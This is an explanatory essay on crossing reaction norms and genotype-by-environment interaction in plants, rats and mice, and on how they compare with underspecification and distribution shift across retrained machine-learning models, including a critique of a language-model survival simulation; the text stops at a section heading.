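# Crossing reaction norms and rank reversal compared with underspecification in machine learning

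## Reaction norms, rank reversal and underspecification

A reaction norm is the set of trait values that one genotype, or hereditary type, shows across a range of environments. Biologists usually draw it as a line or curve, with the environment along the bottom and the trait up the side. When the lines of two genotypes cross, the result is a rank reversal, meaning that the genotype that does better in one environment does worse in the other. A similar problem occurs in machine learning, where several models can score alike on ordinary test data but differ widely, or change rank, when the data change. Researchers call the condition behind this problem underspecification.

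A small table with invented numbers can show the important patterns. A, B and C stand for three genotypes of one plant species, the two environments are moist and dry soil, and the entries are average heights in centimetres.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 80 | −12 |
| B | 90 | 78 | −12 |
| C | 91 | 86 | −5 |

Each row can be plotted as a line from the first height to the second. A and B both lose 12 cm, so their lines are parallel, with A 2 cm taller at each end. The lines of B and C diverge, with C taller by 1 cm in moist soil and by 8 cm in dry. The lines of A and C cross, because A is 1 cm taller in moist soil but C is 6 cm taller in dry. A grower who wanted tall plants and compared A and C only on moist plots would therefore choose the wrong one for a dry field.

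### The terms from genetics

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction* defines a genotype as a type that describes a set of hereditary constituents, for most purposes an organism's DNA. The phenotype is the set of an organism's characteristics, or traits, such as its size, its metabolism and the way it moves. The phenotype develops from the genotype in a way that depends on the environment. Experimenters use "genotype" more loosely. As Saltz, Bell and colleagues (2018) explain in *Why does the magnitude of genotype‐by‐environment interaction vary?*, the word can mean any genetic grouping, such as a clone, a family of siblings or a whole population. Environments may be discrete (light or dark), continuous (temperature) or random (the weather of a particular year).

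The zoologist Richard Woltereck introduced the reaction norm (*Reaktionsnorm*) in 1909, after raising genetically uniform lines of the water flea *Daphnia* under different conditions. He plotted head height against food level and saw that the response differed between lines, as Peirson recounts in *Richard Woltereck's Concept of Reaktionsnorm*. Woltereck used the term for everything a genotype could become in any environment, whereas biologists now commonly use it for one trait across the environments of one study.

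Genotype-by-environment interaction is the statistical name for what Woltereck saw. Saltz and colleagues define it as present whenever the reaction norms of at least two genotypes are not parallel. In the table, A and B show no interaction, but B and C do, and so do A and C. Between B and C, a grower would choose the same genotype in both soils, and only the size of its advantage changes, whereas the right choice between A and C depends on the soil. Because "interaction" covers both cases, two narrower terms are useful: unequal spread, where genotypes differ more in one environment than in another, and rank reversal. The two can occur together, as they do for A and C, where the gap changes sign and widens from 1 cm to 6 cm.

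Reaction norms can be parallel without being flat. A and B each lose 12 cm in dry soil, so both are plastic, meaning that the trait changes with the environment. Gomulkiewicz and Stinchcombe (2022), in *Phenotypic plasticity made simple, but not too simple*, warn that a lack of interaction does not imply a lack of plasticity. They also warn that conclusions drawn from two environments, as in a two-column table, may not hold when a third is added. With two, every reaction norm is a straight segment, and genotypes can be ranked by how much they change. With three, the ranking can depend on the formula used to measure plasticity. In their counterexample, one genotype varies more overall, while the other has the larger single difference between two environments.

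### One trait treated as two

In *The Problem of Environment and Selection*, the geneticist Douglas Falconer (1952) proposed measuring how far the ranking in one environment carries over to another by treating performance in the two environments as two different traits. Height in moist soil is one trait and height in dry soil is another, just like height and leaf length, and geneticists already knew how to measure the correlation between two traits. Falconer wanted to know whether breeders should select animals in the environment where the improved breed will have to live, or in a kinder one where the desired trait shows up more clearly. The answer depends partly on how strongly the two "traits" are correlated.

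This idea leads to a measure called the cross-environment genetic correlation, written r_g. It is the correlation, across all the genotypes, between their true genetic values in one environment and their true values in another. "True" here means free of measurement noise. Raw scores always contain some noise, so estimating r_g from them takes care. The correlation ranges from −1 to +1. Via and Lande (1985), in *Genotype-Environment Interaction and the Evolution of Phenotypic Plasticity*, read a value of +1 as a sign that the trait has the same genetic basis in both environments. A value between −1 and +1 means that partly different gene variants affect the trait in the two environments, or that the same variants have different effects there.

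The correlation also has a geometrical interpretation, which fits the table. For straight reaction norms, Falconer (1990), in *Selection in different environments*, worked out which arrangements produce correlations of +1 and −1. Parallel lines give +1. Lines that all meet at one point give +1 if the point lies outside the range between the two environments, and −1 if it lies inside. Taken as pairs, A and B therefore have a correlation of +1, as do B and C, while A and C have a correlation of −1. The correlation for all three together is 0.24 if we treat the invented heights as noise-free.

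The lines for the pair B and C are not parallel, yet their correlation is perfect, because a correlation does not depend on how widely the values spread in each environment. So although an r_g below +1 implies interaction, interaction can also occur when r_g is +1 if the lines fan out.

Real populations mix all of these patterns. Falconer illustrated this with the heights of ten inbred lines of *Nicotiana rustica*, a kind of tobacco, in the two most extreme of eight combinations of sowing date and planting density. Although the genetic correlation was 0.93, which most people would call high, 7 of the 45 pairs of lines, about one in six, had reaction norms that crossed between the two environments, so the lines in those pairs changed rank. Another 37 pairs had reaction norms that would meet only outside that range, and one pair had parallel norms.

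### The terms from machine learning

A model here is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an answer, such as the name of the animal in it. Its answers depend on many adjustable values, called weights. An engineer trains the model by supplying examples with their right answers, while an algorithm gradually changes the weights so that the model's answers match the right ones more often. The examples come from the training distribution, which determines which kinds of case appear and how often.

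Before training, the engineer randomly sets aside some examples to test the model on later. This held-out test guards against a model that has merely memorised its training examples. But the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, so a good score shows only that the model handles new examples from that source, which is called in-distribution performance.

Training also involves chance, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are chosen at random. A computer derives these choices from a single number, the training seed. Retraining with the same code and data but a different seed produces a somewhat different model.

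Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on. The model's performance on the later data is called out-of-distribution performance. Shift can occur when a hospital buys a new scanner or a shop's customers grow older. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) separate two sources of shift that can look identical in the data: a change in the population itself and a fault in the software that prepares the model's inputs. They also caution that detecting a shift does not show how it affects the model. That requires the model's score under the new conditions, just as a breeder has to measure a plant's height in dry soil and cannot work it out from the rainfall.

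With these terms, the numbers in the table can also describe machine learning. Let A, B and C be the same image classifier trained from three different seeds. The first environment is the held-out test, the second is the same photographs after heavy blurring, and the entries are percentages of correct answers. The three runs score 92, 90 and 91 in-distribution. If the held-out test has 500 images, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a sensible engineer would call this a tie and might well keep whichever model finished training first. Under blur, the scores are 80, 78 and 86.

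### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022; first circulated in November 2020) gives the standard definition. The paper uses "pipeline" to mean the full procedure for training and validating a predictor. A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong test performance. Standard practice treats these predictors as interchangeable, but they may behave very differently once in use.

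A held-out test accepts every model that scores above a certain threshold and doesn't distinguish between them. Which of these models the engineer gets then depends on arbitrary details. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a plain-language account of the same work, list the seed, the order of the data and even the hardware. They describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements that people have in mind for a model and those that the pipeline enforces. Here, the engineer wanted a classifier that also works on blurred photographs, but the pipeline didn't enforce that requirement.

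Underspecification is therefore a property of the pipeline. A single trained model cannot be underspecified, just as a single genotype cannot show genotype-by-environment interaction, because both concepts describe differences among a set of alternatives. The closest parallel in biology is a kind of interaction called cryptic genetic variation, which is always present but does not show under ordinary conditions. Saltz and colleagues illustrate it with two genotypes whose reaction norms are similar and parallel across the environments typical for their population but diverge dramatically in environments new to it.

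Later papers have extended the term in two ways. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) starts from the same definition but represents underspecification as the variance in a medical-imaging model's overall score across seeds. This resembles quantitative genetics, which routinely splits variance into components. However, the variance on one test doesn't show whether the models that do best on it also do best on another. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to models that keep adapting to unlabelled data after training. Here the alternatives are equally confident in their predictions but differ in their boundaries between classes. In each case, several solutions tie on the measure being optimised and differ on something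 else, but the measure on which they tie has changed, so results for one kind of tie may not hold for another.

### Underspecified and structural failure

Models can also fail under shift for a reason that repeated retraining would not expose. Suppose a model has to tell malignant skin lesions from harmless ones in photographs, and the clinic's staff draw an ink mark beside lesions that worry them. The staff have examined the patient, so the ink carries information that the lesion's appearance in the photograph does not. Any model that reaches the best held-out score must therefore use the ink. At a clinic where nobody draws marks, every retrained model does worse for the same reason. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from this kind of structural failure, in which the training data conflict with the intended use and in-distribution success requires the misleading feature.

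If the staff instead mark every lesion with a ragged border and no others, the ink and the border carry the same information. A model that relies on the border then scores the same as one that relies on the ink. Nothing in the training data favours either model, and the random seed may determine which one training produces. At the clinic without ink, the border model performs as before, but the ink model fails. In this case the pipeline could have returned a good model, and perhaps did on some runs, but the held-out test could not distinguish it from the one that relies on ink.

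In the pure structural case, the reaction norms of the retrainings would fall steeply and in parallel, which is plasticity without interaction. In the underspecified case, they would start from almost the same point and spread apart. Real pipelines may well have both problems at once, but the two need different remedies. Choosing more carefully among retrainings can help if some of them are good, but if all of them depend on the ink, the data or the training objective has to change.

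The distinction also shows that r_g does not measure a drop in performance shared by all the models, even with noiseless scores and a large sample. If every score in the table's second column were 40 lower, the correlation would still be 0.24, because a correlation does not depend on the scores' average or spread. A set of models could all perform much worse under shift, keep the same order and have an r_g of +1.

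Breeders have long had to choose among candidates that look alike in the test plot but will have to perform elsewhere, and they have measurements for this purpose. The same measurements might help us estimate a model's robustness, meaning how well it will keep performing when the data shift. A genetic correlation (r_g) near +1 between the held-out test and some shift would mean that models rank similarly on both. A low r_g would mean that choosing the top scorer on the test is little better than choosing at random for performance under that shift. These interpretations hold only if a training run resembles a genotype closely enough for r_g to mean the same thing in machine learning as in a field trial.

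## What counts as a genotype, an environment and a trait in a trained model

To compute an r_g for trained models, researchers must first decide what to compare, under which conditions, and on what score. The first choice is rarely difficult for a potato breeder, because a clone is an obvious unit, but an engineer has several candidates for the "genotype". These lead to different experiments and sometimes to opposite interpretations of the same numbers.

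### The unit and its replicates

The narrowest candidate for the genotype is a single set of trained weights, produced by one training run. A broader candidate is the training pipeline, with the model trained from each seed as one example. A model family, such as all the language models a company has released under one name, is broader still.

The three invented classifiers from the previous section, A, B and C, scored 80, 78 and 86 under blur. If each run is a genotype, the 8-point gap between B and C is a finding, and the noise comes from the choice of test images, since another 500 photographs would have given slightly different scores. A larger test set would reduce that noise, while more seeds would only add more genotypes.

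Now suppose the engineer wants to compare this pipeline with a rival one. A, B and C become three replicates of a single genotype, whose score under blur is their mean, 81.3. The same 8-point gap now counts as noise, and the spread between the runs gives the mean a standard error of 2.4 points. More photographs would hardly reduce that error, because most of it comes from having only three seeds.

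| Genotype | Replicates | Noise | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained set of weights | Test items | Which items the test includes | Which saved model to use |
| A training pipeline | Seeds, each tested on many items | Differences between retrainings, plus the items | Which pipeline to train with |
| A model family | Member models | Differences between members, plus the items | Whose models to adopt |

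Experiments often have several sources of noise at once. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a study built on repeated trainings of the language model BERT, lists the seed of the initial training, the seed of the later fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) and the finite test set. The paper proposes a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, and summarises a training procedure by its average behaviour over seeds. This average is suitable for choosing between procedures but not between saved models, because it removes the differences between seeds that make up underspecification.

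Test items also differ slightly from the replicates in a field trial, where each tree of a clone stands in its own patch of soil. Every model in a comparison is usually tested on the same photographs, so a test item resembles a block, a piece of ground on which the experimenter plants every genotype. A hard photograph lowers most models' scores, much as a poor block stunts most of the clones, and this shared effect largely cancels when we compare the models. An ordinary classifier gives the same answer each time it receives the same photograph, but a language model that picks its words partly at random does not, so repeated answers to one question add another layer of replication.

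### Environments and traits

Biologists use "environment" broadly. Gomulkiewicz and Stinchcombe allow it to be physical or biotic, to have one component or many, and even to be internal to the organism, as age is. By that standard, at least three things can count as a model's environment: the test data, the prompt and other conditions of use, and the training data.

Blurring the photographs changes the test data, whereas a new prompt changes only the instructions around the questions, for example by telling a language model to answer as a doctor or a merchant. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) treats the prompt as an environment and compares it with the chemicals that predators release into the water around water fleas (*Daphnia*). A flea that detects these chemicals grows a protective helmet and a tail spine, while a genetically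 identical flea in clean water does not. Similarly, a transformer (the type of network behind most large language models) with fixed weights gives different outputs for different prompts.

The trait can be any behaviour that someone can score the same way in every environment. Accuracy is the usual choice, and higher accuracy is always better. For some other traits, the best value depends on the environment. The flea's helmet changes sharply in size between safe and dangerous water, which helps keep the flea's survival steady, so one genotype can have a steep reaction norm for one trait and a flatter one for another. Like helmet size, the share of requests that a chatbot refuses should change with the environment. It should be high for dangerous requests and low for harmless ones, so a flat reaction norm for refusals would be bad.

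### Finished weights and growing organisms

The biggest difference between the two cases is when the environment acts. Dry soil affects a plant while it grows, so the plant a breeder measures at harvest is partly a product of that soil. A blurred photograph is given to a model after training, so it changes the model's output but not its weights.

This makes the machine-learning case simpler in some ways. An engineer can test one set of weights under every condition, whereas a breeder needs many copies of a genotype because each plant grows up only once. A model's score on a mix of conditions is also easy to predict. If half the photographs in a new test are blurred, classifier A should score 86, halfway between its 92 on ordinary photographs and its 80 on blurred ones. A plant that has a moist spring and a dry summer won't necessarily reach the average of its genotype's heights in moist and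 dry conditions.

The contrast has exceptions on both sides. An animal can meet many environments within its lifetime, and Gomulkiewicz and Stinchcombe mention daily swings in temperature. A test distribution resembles these passing conditions more than it resembles the soil. Some models also keep changing in use, such as those that adapt to unlabelled data after training. For them, the order of the test items can matter, and the simple averaging above fails.

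A stronger reply is to treat the training data as the environment. In an experiment that fits this reading, Ku and colleagues trained small transformers to predict points on a sine curve, with ten example points in each prompt. They varied how much the curve changed between training steps and how noisy the example points were. After 50,000 steps, they tested the models on prompts whose curve conflicted with the current training curve, and checked which of the two the model's answer matched more closely. The score runs from 0, for a model that relies only on its weights, to 1, for one that relies only on the prompt.

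Models whose training curve changed quickly, and whose example points were accurate, relied strongly on the prompt. This reliance fell as the training curve became more stable, and with a nearly constant curve the models relied almost entirely on their weights. A second task, with handwritten characters, gave a similar pattern, except that when the labels in the prompt were always correct, the model still used them even if they never changed during training.

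A plot of that score against the stability of the training data is a reaction norm, with the developmental environment on the horizontal axis. But Ku and colleagues used one architecture for each task, so their curves show plasticity and cannot show interaction. Showing interaction would require training several pipelines on the same range of data. Ku and colleagues also interpret their experiment differently, treating training as evolution and the weights as the genotype. On the developmental reading, the weights correspond to the grown plant, and the genotype has to be something that exists before training, such as the architecture and the code.

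The seed might also be part of that genotype, since seed 7 can fix the same starting weights for two training sets. We would need an experiment to find out whether a seed that turns out well on one training set also tends to turn out well on the other. If it doesn't, r_g over seeds will be zero and only pipelines will be useful as genotypes. This doesn't affect an engineer choosing among fifty trained models. For that choice, the finished weights are the right unit and the test data is the right environment, as in a study of one speech model retrained from many seeds.

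### Seeds have no parents

A geneticist might still object to calling a training run a genotype. Quantitative genetics works because parents pass on gene variants, which makes relatives resemble each other. A breeding value, for example, measures how good an individual's offspring will be on average. A seed has no parents, and runs from seeds 7 and 8 are no more alike than runs from seeds 7 and 8,000. On this view, a "genetic" correlation over seeds would be genetic in name only.

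The objection is right about breeding values, but plenty of plant breeding doesn't need them. Growers multiply potatoes by planting tubers, so each new plant carries the whole genotype of the old one, including combinations of gene variants whose effects sexual reproduction would break up. Aalborg, Romé and colleagues (2025), in *The transmission ability in a population of elite tetraploid potatoes*, therefore say that breeders can pick a variety for the market on its total genetic value, but should pick parents on the additive part, which survives the reshuffling of genes in later generations. In their 5,013 clones, bred from 18 parents, additive effects were larger for some traits and non-additive effects for others.

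Sugarcane breeders make the same distinction. According to the review *Genomic Selection in Sugarcane*, they use all the genetic variation to predict the gain from selecting superior plants, but only the additive part to predict which parents to cross. The two can differ a lot because the additive share for cane yield has long been low. *Modeling of genetic gain for single traits from marker-assisted seedling selection* notes that conclusions about genetic gain from purely additive models do not carry over directly to crops that growers propagate as clones.

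An engineer choosing among fifty trained runs is like a grower choosing among clones, because the chosen model will spread through exact copies. The engineer therefore needs the correlation between total genotypic values in two environments and can ignore inheritance.

Foresters already estimate this correlation for trees. Li, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Age trends of genetic parameters and genotype-by-environment interactions for growth traits*, followed 20 eucalyptus clones for nearly eight years at three sites in southern China with similar climates but different soils, ranging from acidic to alkaline. The genetic correlation for growth was strong between one pair of sites, intermediate between another and weak between the third. The statistical model had terms for the clone and its interaction with the site, but none for parentage. In cypress clones, *Genotypic and environmental effect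 on male flower production in Cupressus sempervirens clones* found correlations from 0.40 to 0.92, depending on the pair of environments. In *Growth adaptability and stability in Catalpa bungei clones*, the top of the ranking also changed, with a different clone best for height at each of three sites.

Clonal correlations hold only for the clones in the trial. The 20 eucalyptus clones came from five groups, which included both pure species and hybrids, and the results apply to that mixture. Similarly, an r_g calculated over fifty seeds of one pipeline applies only to that pipeline, and adding runs from a second could change it.

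A high r_g might mean that the same learned features drive both scores, as when every model that relies on a lesion's ragged border does well at both clinics, but a researcher would have to examine the models themselves to find out. It can't indicate a shared genetic basis, because training runs have no gene variants.

Several tools of quantitative genetics have no counterpart for training runs. Breeders use a pedigree to improve the estimate for one plant with data from its relatives, but training runs have no pedigree. Testing forty-nine runs under blur shows the average and spread to expect for a fiftieth, but not where it will rank, though its held-out score might help predict that. Runs also have no additive variance, which breeders use to predict offspring. If an engineer picks the best of fifty runs this year and retrains from new seeds next year, there is no reason to expect the advantage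 to carry over.

### Generations without a second environment

Some models have parents, in the sense that developers train new models on the output of old ones or merge models by averaging their weights. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) treats training on another model's output as asexual inheritance and merging as sexual reproduction, and tests how well population genetics describes both.

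His basic model represents knowledge as a set of items, each with a probability. An item stands for a fact or a capability and corresponds to a gene variant. To produce a child, the model draws *n* samples from the parent, adds *m* samples of real data, and sets the child's probabilities to the frequencies in the combined pool. Rare items can vanish by chance, as rare gene variants do in a small population. Real data act like immigrants. When they are a small minority of the pool, long-run diversity is about 2*m*/(2*m* + 1) of the diversity in the real data, so one real sample per generation preserves two thirds of it and ten preserve 95%, however large *n* is.

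Gilestro also found that merged language-model specialists outperformed each of their parents across random seeds. Merging might give breeding values a meaning for models, since a model's breeding value could be the average performance of its merges with many partners. Potato breeders already estimate a similar quantity for each parent.

Gilestro's framework lacks a second environment. The real data follow one reference distribution, which stays the same over all generations, and the analysis measures how much of it a lineage keeps. A reaction norm would need at least two such distributions and a score for every model on each. The basic model also tracks diversity among the items inside a single learner, whereas r_g depends on differences between learners. The framework can therefore help predict what a lineage will forget, but not whether two of its members will change rank when the distribution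 shifts.

### Four language models in a survival game

Jeong's *Model Medicine* (2026) comes much closer to a study of reaction norms. Its Four Shell Model treats a language model's weights as its DNA, or "Core", and treats the hardware, the instructions and the surroundings as layers of conditions, or "Shells", around it. The boundary between Core and Shells is partly a choice. Jeong counts quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, as part of the hardware, but someone else might call the quantised weights a new genotype.

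The evidence comes from a simulation called Agora-12, in which the trait is survival. Twelve AI agents start with 100 units of energy and have 50 turns to trade, speak, rest or move between three locations, while droughts and plagues occur at random. The project page, *Agora-12*, reports 60 runs with four models: EXAONE 3.5, Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Jeong used an analysis of variance, which tests whether groups differ by more than chance would produce, to compare survival across models and prompt languages (English or Korean). The interaction was significant (F = 2.99, p = 0.039), so the effect of the prompt's language depended on the model. The p-value fits an analysis that treats the 60 runs, rather than the 720 agents, as replicates, which is the right choice because agents in one run share a village and its disasters. But *Agora-12* notes that the English prompts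 contained more advice on how to survive, so the test cannot separate the effect of language from that of the extra advice.

A separate comparison varied the persona. Mistral's survival rate was 95% when the prompt made it a Citizen and 15% when it was a Merchant. EXAONE's rates were 55% and 20%. These reaction norms cross, since Mistral leads by 40 points as a Citizen and trails by 5 as a Merchant. There is much stronger evidence that the two models respond differently to the change of persona than that their reaction norms cross, because the crossing depends on the 5-point gap. If each figure came from 20 agents, that gap would be a single survivor.

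Four models are enough to show that these particular models respond differently to a prompt, but far too few to estimate r_g. Even with noiseless scores, an observed correlation of 0.5 over four models would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.89 to 0.99. The four also differ in developer, size and training data, and nobody retrained any of them, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a pipeline from random variation between training runs.

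Jeong's index of sensitivity to personas is inconsistent. *Model Medicine* defines it as the difference between a model's best and worst survival rates, which cannot exceed 100 percentage points, yet Mistral's value is 950. EXAONE's value is 6.00, although its best and worst rates differ by 35 points. The 950 could be a ratio, with 95% divided by 0.1% to avoid dividing by zero, but then its size would depend mostly on the arbitrary 0.1%. M-CARE's *Extreme Persona Sensitivity* (2026), a case report from the same project, gives about 150 for EXAONE and about 50 for Haiku, where *Agora-12* gives 6.00 and 1.66. The raw survival rates are a better guide to sensitivity than any of these values.

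The figure 49.5% also seems to have changed meaning between documents. In *Model Medicine*, an agent's starting position explains up to 49.5% of the variance in behaviour. On the project page, 49.5% is the survival rate of agents that started in the market, compared with 6.9% for those that started in the plaza. Either way, starting position had a large effect, and a trial that let it vary along with the persona could easily attribute the effect of one to the other. Jeong ranks the Agora-12 data as case-report material, useful for suggesting hypotheses.

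He followed it up with a milder simulation, and *Walkable Genotypes* (Jeong, 2026) reports that four early findings did not replicate. For instance, with three seeds, agents with earlier experience defended themselves in 13% of turns and fresh agents in 3%, but with five seeds the figures were 4% and 8%.

Haiku spent more of its turns than Flash speaking to or supporting its partner, and Flash spent more exploring. This difference held up over ten runs of each pairing of the two models. With a Haiku partner, Haiku spent an average of about 75% of its turns on speech and support, and Flash spent 19%. With a Flash partner, Haiku spent 50% and Flash 26%. If we treat the partner as the environment, the gap changes size but the ranking doesn't reverse, though this compares only two genotypes.

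Flash wasted 37.5% of its actions in Agora-12 but did not show this weakness in the milder follow-up simulation. Jeong takes this as a sign that only stress brings the weakness out. However, the follow-up used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are newer than the models on the project page, and the original paper did not record exact versions. The weakness may have disappeared because the environment was milder or because the genotype, here the model version, was different.

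## How biologists test the same genotypes in several environments

Biologists put the same genotypes into every environment they want to compare. This avoids the problem in Jeong's follow-up, where the model versions changed along with the environment. They also assign individuals to environments at random and test several individuals of each genotype in each environment. Without these precautions, crossing lines on a graph may reflect only which plants happened to grow where.

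### Copies, random assignment and replicates

Suppose a grower raises one plant each of genotypes A and C on dry soil, and the C plant grows 6 cm taller. C may be the better genotype for dry soil, or that plant may have started from a bigger seed. With ten plants of each genotype, the grower can measure how much plants of the same genotype vary and compare the 6 cm difference with that variation. Replication alone wouldn't separate the effect of genotype from that of moisture if all ten C plants stood at the damp end of the field, so the grower assigns positions at random.

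Ideally, a trial also includes several moist fields and several dry ones, though this is expensive and experimenters often skip it. A single moist field and a single dry one will differ in slope, pests and past crops as well as water. If A and C change rank between them, the grower knows that the ranking depends on the field, but not whether it depends on water.

A common garden is a trial in which biologists grow plants of different origins side by side. The plants share soil and weather, so consistent differences between them are probably genetic. Planting the same genotypes in several gardens shows whether those differences persist. Gylander (2012), for example, compared 242 aspen clones from Alberta across 13 common gardens after five to eight growing seasons. Genetic differences accounted for 36% to 64% of the variation in height and trunk diameter, so even at that age the size of a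 single tree did not reliably indicate the average size of its clone.

A transplant experiment moves plants from their native site to another. In a reciprocal transplant, each population grows both at its own site and at the other's, so biologists can see whether each does better at home.

### Clones, inbred lines and split families

Clones give the most direct comparison, because both ends of a reaction norm belong to the same genotype. If two reaction norms cross and the replicates are good enough, the genotypes have changed rank. Burdon and Shelbourne (1974), in *The Use of Vegetative Propagules for Obtaining Genetic Information*, explain that foresters can estimate how much of the variation is genotypic from as few as two cuttings per clone. If they plant the cuttings on several sites, they can also estimate the interaction between genotype and site. In theory, clones provide this information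 far more efficiently than families of seedlings.

Most laboratory animals are harder to clone, so breeders mate close relatives for many generations until the members of a line are almost identical genetically. Other laboratories can then raise more animals of the same line, even years later. Saltz and colleagues note that interaction is easier to detect in clones and inbred lines than in wild individuals. In wild animals, the gene variants that cause the interaction occur in many different combinations with other genes, which obscures their effect. But inbred lines of a species that normally avoids inbreeding can be unusually sensitive to their surroundings. They may therefore show a larger interaction than the wild population does, which would make the results less informative about that population.

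Fish breeders often split families instead, sending some of a pair's offspring to one environment and others to another. Full siblings share half of their gene variants on average, so the line on the graph joins two family averages and doesn't show how any single fish would have done in the other environment. With a pedigree, breeders can still estimate the genetic correlation between breeding values in the two environments.

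Testing the same saved models under several distribution shifts is equivalent to a clonal trial. Training with new seeds on each of several datasets is closer to a split-family design, because researchers can compare the pipelines' average results but learn little about any single model.

### Plants at three altitudes

In the 1920s, the botanist Harvey Monroe Hall began moving native Californian plants into contrasting environments. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir of the geneticist Jens Clausen (2024), Hall and his assistants William Hiesey and David Keck eventually concentrated the work in three gardens. One was near sea level at Stanford, one at 4,500 feet (about 1,400 metres) at Mather, near Yosemite, and one at 10,000 feet (about 3,000 metres) at Timberline in the High Sierra. Hall invited Clausen to join them in 1932.

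The group divided individual plants and grew a piece of each in every garden, so they were comparing clones. In the textbook account, plants from near the coast grew well at Stanford but mostly failed at Timberline, where alpine plants of the same species survived. The lines for overall vigour therefore crossed, a pattern biologists call local adaptation.

The gardens differed in temperature, snow cover, length of season and much else, so we cannot tell which of these caused the crossing. Natural selection had also shaped the populations at different altitudes for many generations. Saltz and colleagues point out that such differences between populations reflect past genotype-by-environment interaction, which selection or chance has since sorted between populations. Fifty retrainings of one pipeline have not been sorted in this way, so there is less reason to expect such dramatic crossing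 among them.

### Rats in three kinds of cage

Cooper and Zubek (1958), in *Effects of enriched and restricted early environments on the learning ability*, used two lines of rats, called "bright" and "dull", bred for good or poor performance in mazes. Some rats of each line grew up in groups in cages with many objects to explore, and others in restricted conditions. Cooper and Zubek compared them with rats from ordinary laboratory cages, which also held groups but were otherwise bare.

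The bright rats learned better than the dull ones after growing up in ordinary cages. Enriched cages improved only the dull rats, which then matched the bright ones. Restricted conditions harmed only the bright rats, which fell to the level of the dull ones. This is a strong interaction without rank reversal, because the reaction norms met at both extremes but did not cross.

A researcher who used only enriched cages would have found no difference between the two lines and might have concluded that the selective breeding had no effect. An engineer who sees every retrained model score the same on a held-out test can make a similar mistake.

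The maze test may have caused some of the convergence. If it was too easy for all the enriched rats and too hard for all the restricted ones, it would have hidden real differences between the lines in both groups. A harder test and an easier one would help settle this. Two lines are also too few to give a useful estimate of r_g.

### Mice in three laboratories

Researchers who compare strains of mice usually work in one laboratory and hope that the results hold elsewhere. According to the University of Alberta's *Mouse Behaviour* page, they sometimes take it on faith that a different laboratory will change the average score but not the differences between strains, which amounts to assuming that the reaction norms are parallel.

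In *Genetics of Mouse Behavior*, Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek (1999) tested the same eight mouse genotypes in laboratories in Albany, Edmonton and Portland: six inbred strains, a cross between two of them, and a knockout strain without a working gene for one serotonin receptor. Each laboratory tested 128 mice, 16 of each genotype. The mice were all 77 days old at the start, and testing began at the same local time on the same day. The laboratories used the same apparatus, food, bedding, light cycle and cage-changing days.

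The entries below are effect sizes for strain, laboratory and their interaction. Each is the share of variance a factor would explain if it were the only one in the design, so a row need not add up to 1. A dash means the effect did not reach the trial's significance threshold of p < 0.01.

| Measure | Genotype | Laboratory | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance moved in an open box | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
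| Extra movement after cocaine | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Arm entries in a raised maze | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Time in the maze's open arms | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Time to escape from water | 0.22 | – | – |
| Alcohol drunk | 0.48 | – | – |
| Body weight | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The assumption failed for several measures, but not all. Alcohol drinking was very similar in the three laboratories, so its reaction norms were nearly flat and parallel. But for the number of times a mouse entered an arm of the raised maze, the interaction between genotype and laboratory was more than half as large as the effect of genotype.

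Some reaction norms spread apart, and at least one pair may have crossed. In the open box, the knockout mice moved about as much as their unmodified relatives in Edmonton but more in Portland and Albany, so the gap between the two genotypes varied by site. In the raised maze, the knockouts were more active than their relatives in Portland, no different in Edmonton and somewhat less active in Albany. Those lines cross, but the evidence is stronger for Portland, where the difference was clear (p = 0.02), than for Albany, where it was only a tendency.

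Crabbe and colleagues could not trace the differences to a cause. Tap water, humidity, room layout and batches of cocaine varied between laboratories, and only Portland required filters over the cages. Each laboratory also had its own experimenters, and the one in Edmonton wore a respirator throughout because of a mouse allergy. Half the mice arrived from a supplier five weeks before testing and half grew up on site, but this made almost no difference. In the National Research Council's *Plenary Lecture* (2004), Crabbe concludes that genotype and environment can interact even when nobody can identify the exact environmental source.

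Noise makes the strain rankings less reliable on some of the tests. Each laboratory tested its mice in two batches a week apart. For distance moved, the strains' averages in the two batches correlated at 0.97, 0.74 and 0.87 in the three laboratories. For time in the open arms, a common measure of anxiety, the correlations were only 0.32, 0.52 and 0.26. With averages that noisy, batches from different laboratories should correlate at only about 0.3 to 0.4, even if the true order of the strains were the same everywhere. A changed ranking on that measure is therefore weak evidence of rank reversal. Geneticists correct r_g for this kind of noise.

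Crabbe and colleagues conclude that very large differences between strains are robust, while smaller ones, such as the effect of knocking out a gene, can depend on the laboratory. Models retrained with the same pipeline usually differ only slightly on the held-out test, so comparing them is more like measuring the effect of a knockout than comparing very different strains. Blurring every photograph with one piece of software and running every test on one machine is like testing every strain in a single laboratory.

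Stricter standardisation may not solve the problem. The three laboratories had already tried extremely hard to match their conditions, and Crabbe and colleagues doubted that standard tests would improve replication much. They recommended testing in several laboratories where possible and using several tests of the same kind of behaviour. The engineer could similarly use several blurring programs and photographs from more than one source.

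### Correlations in shrimp, trout and tomatoes

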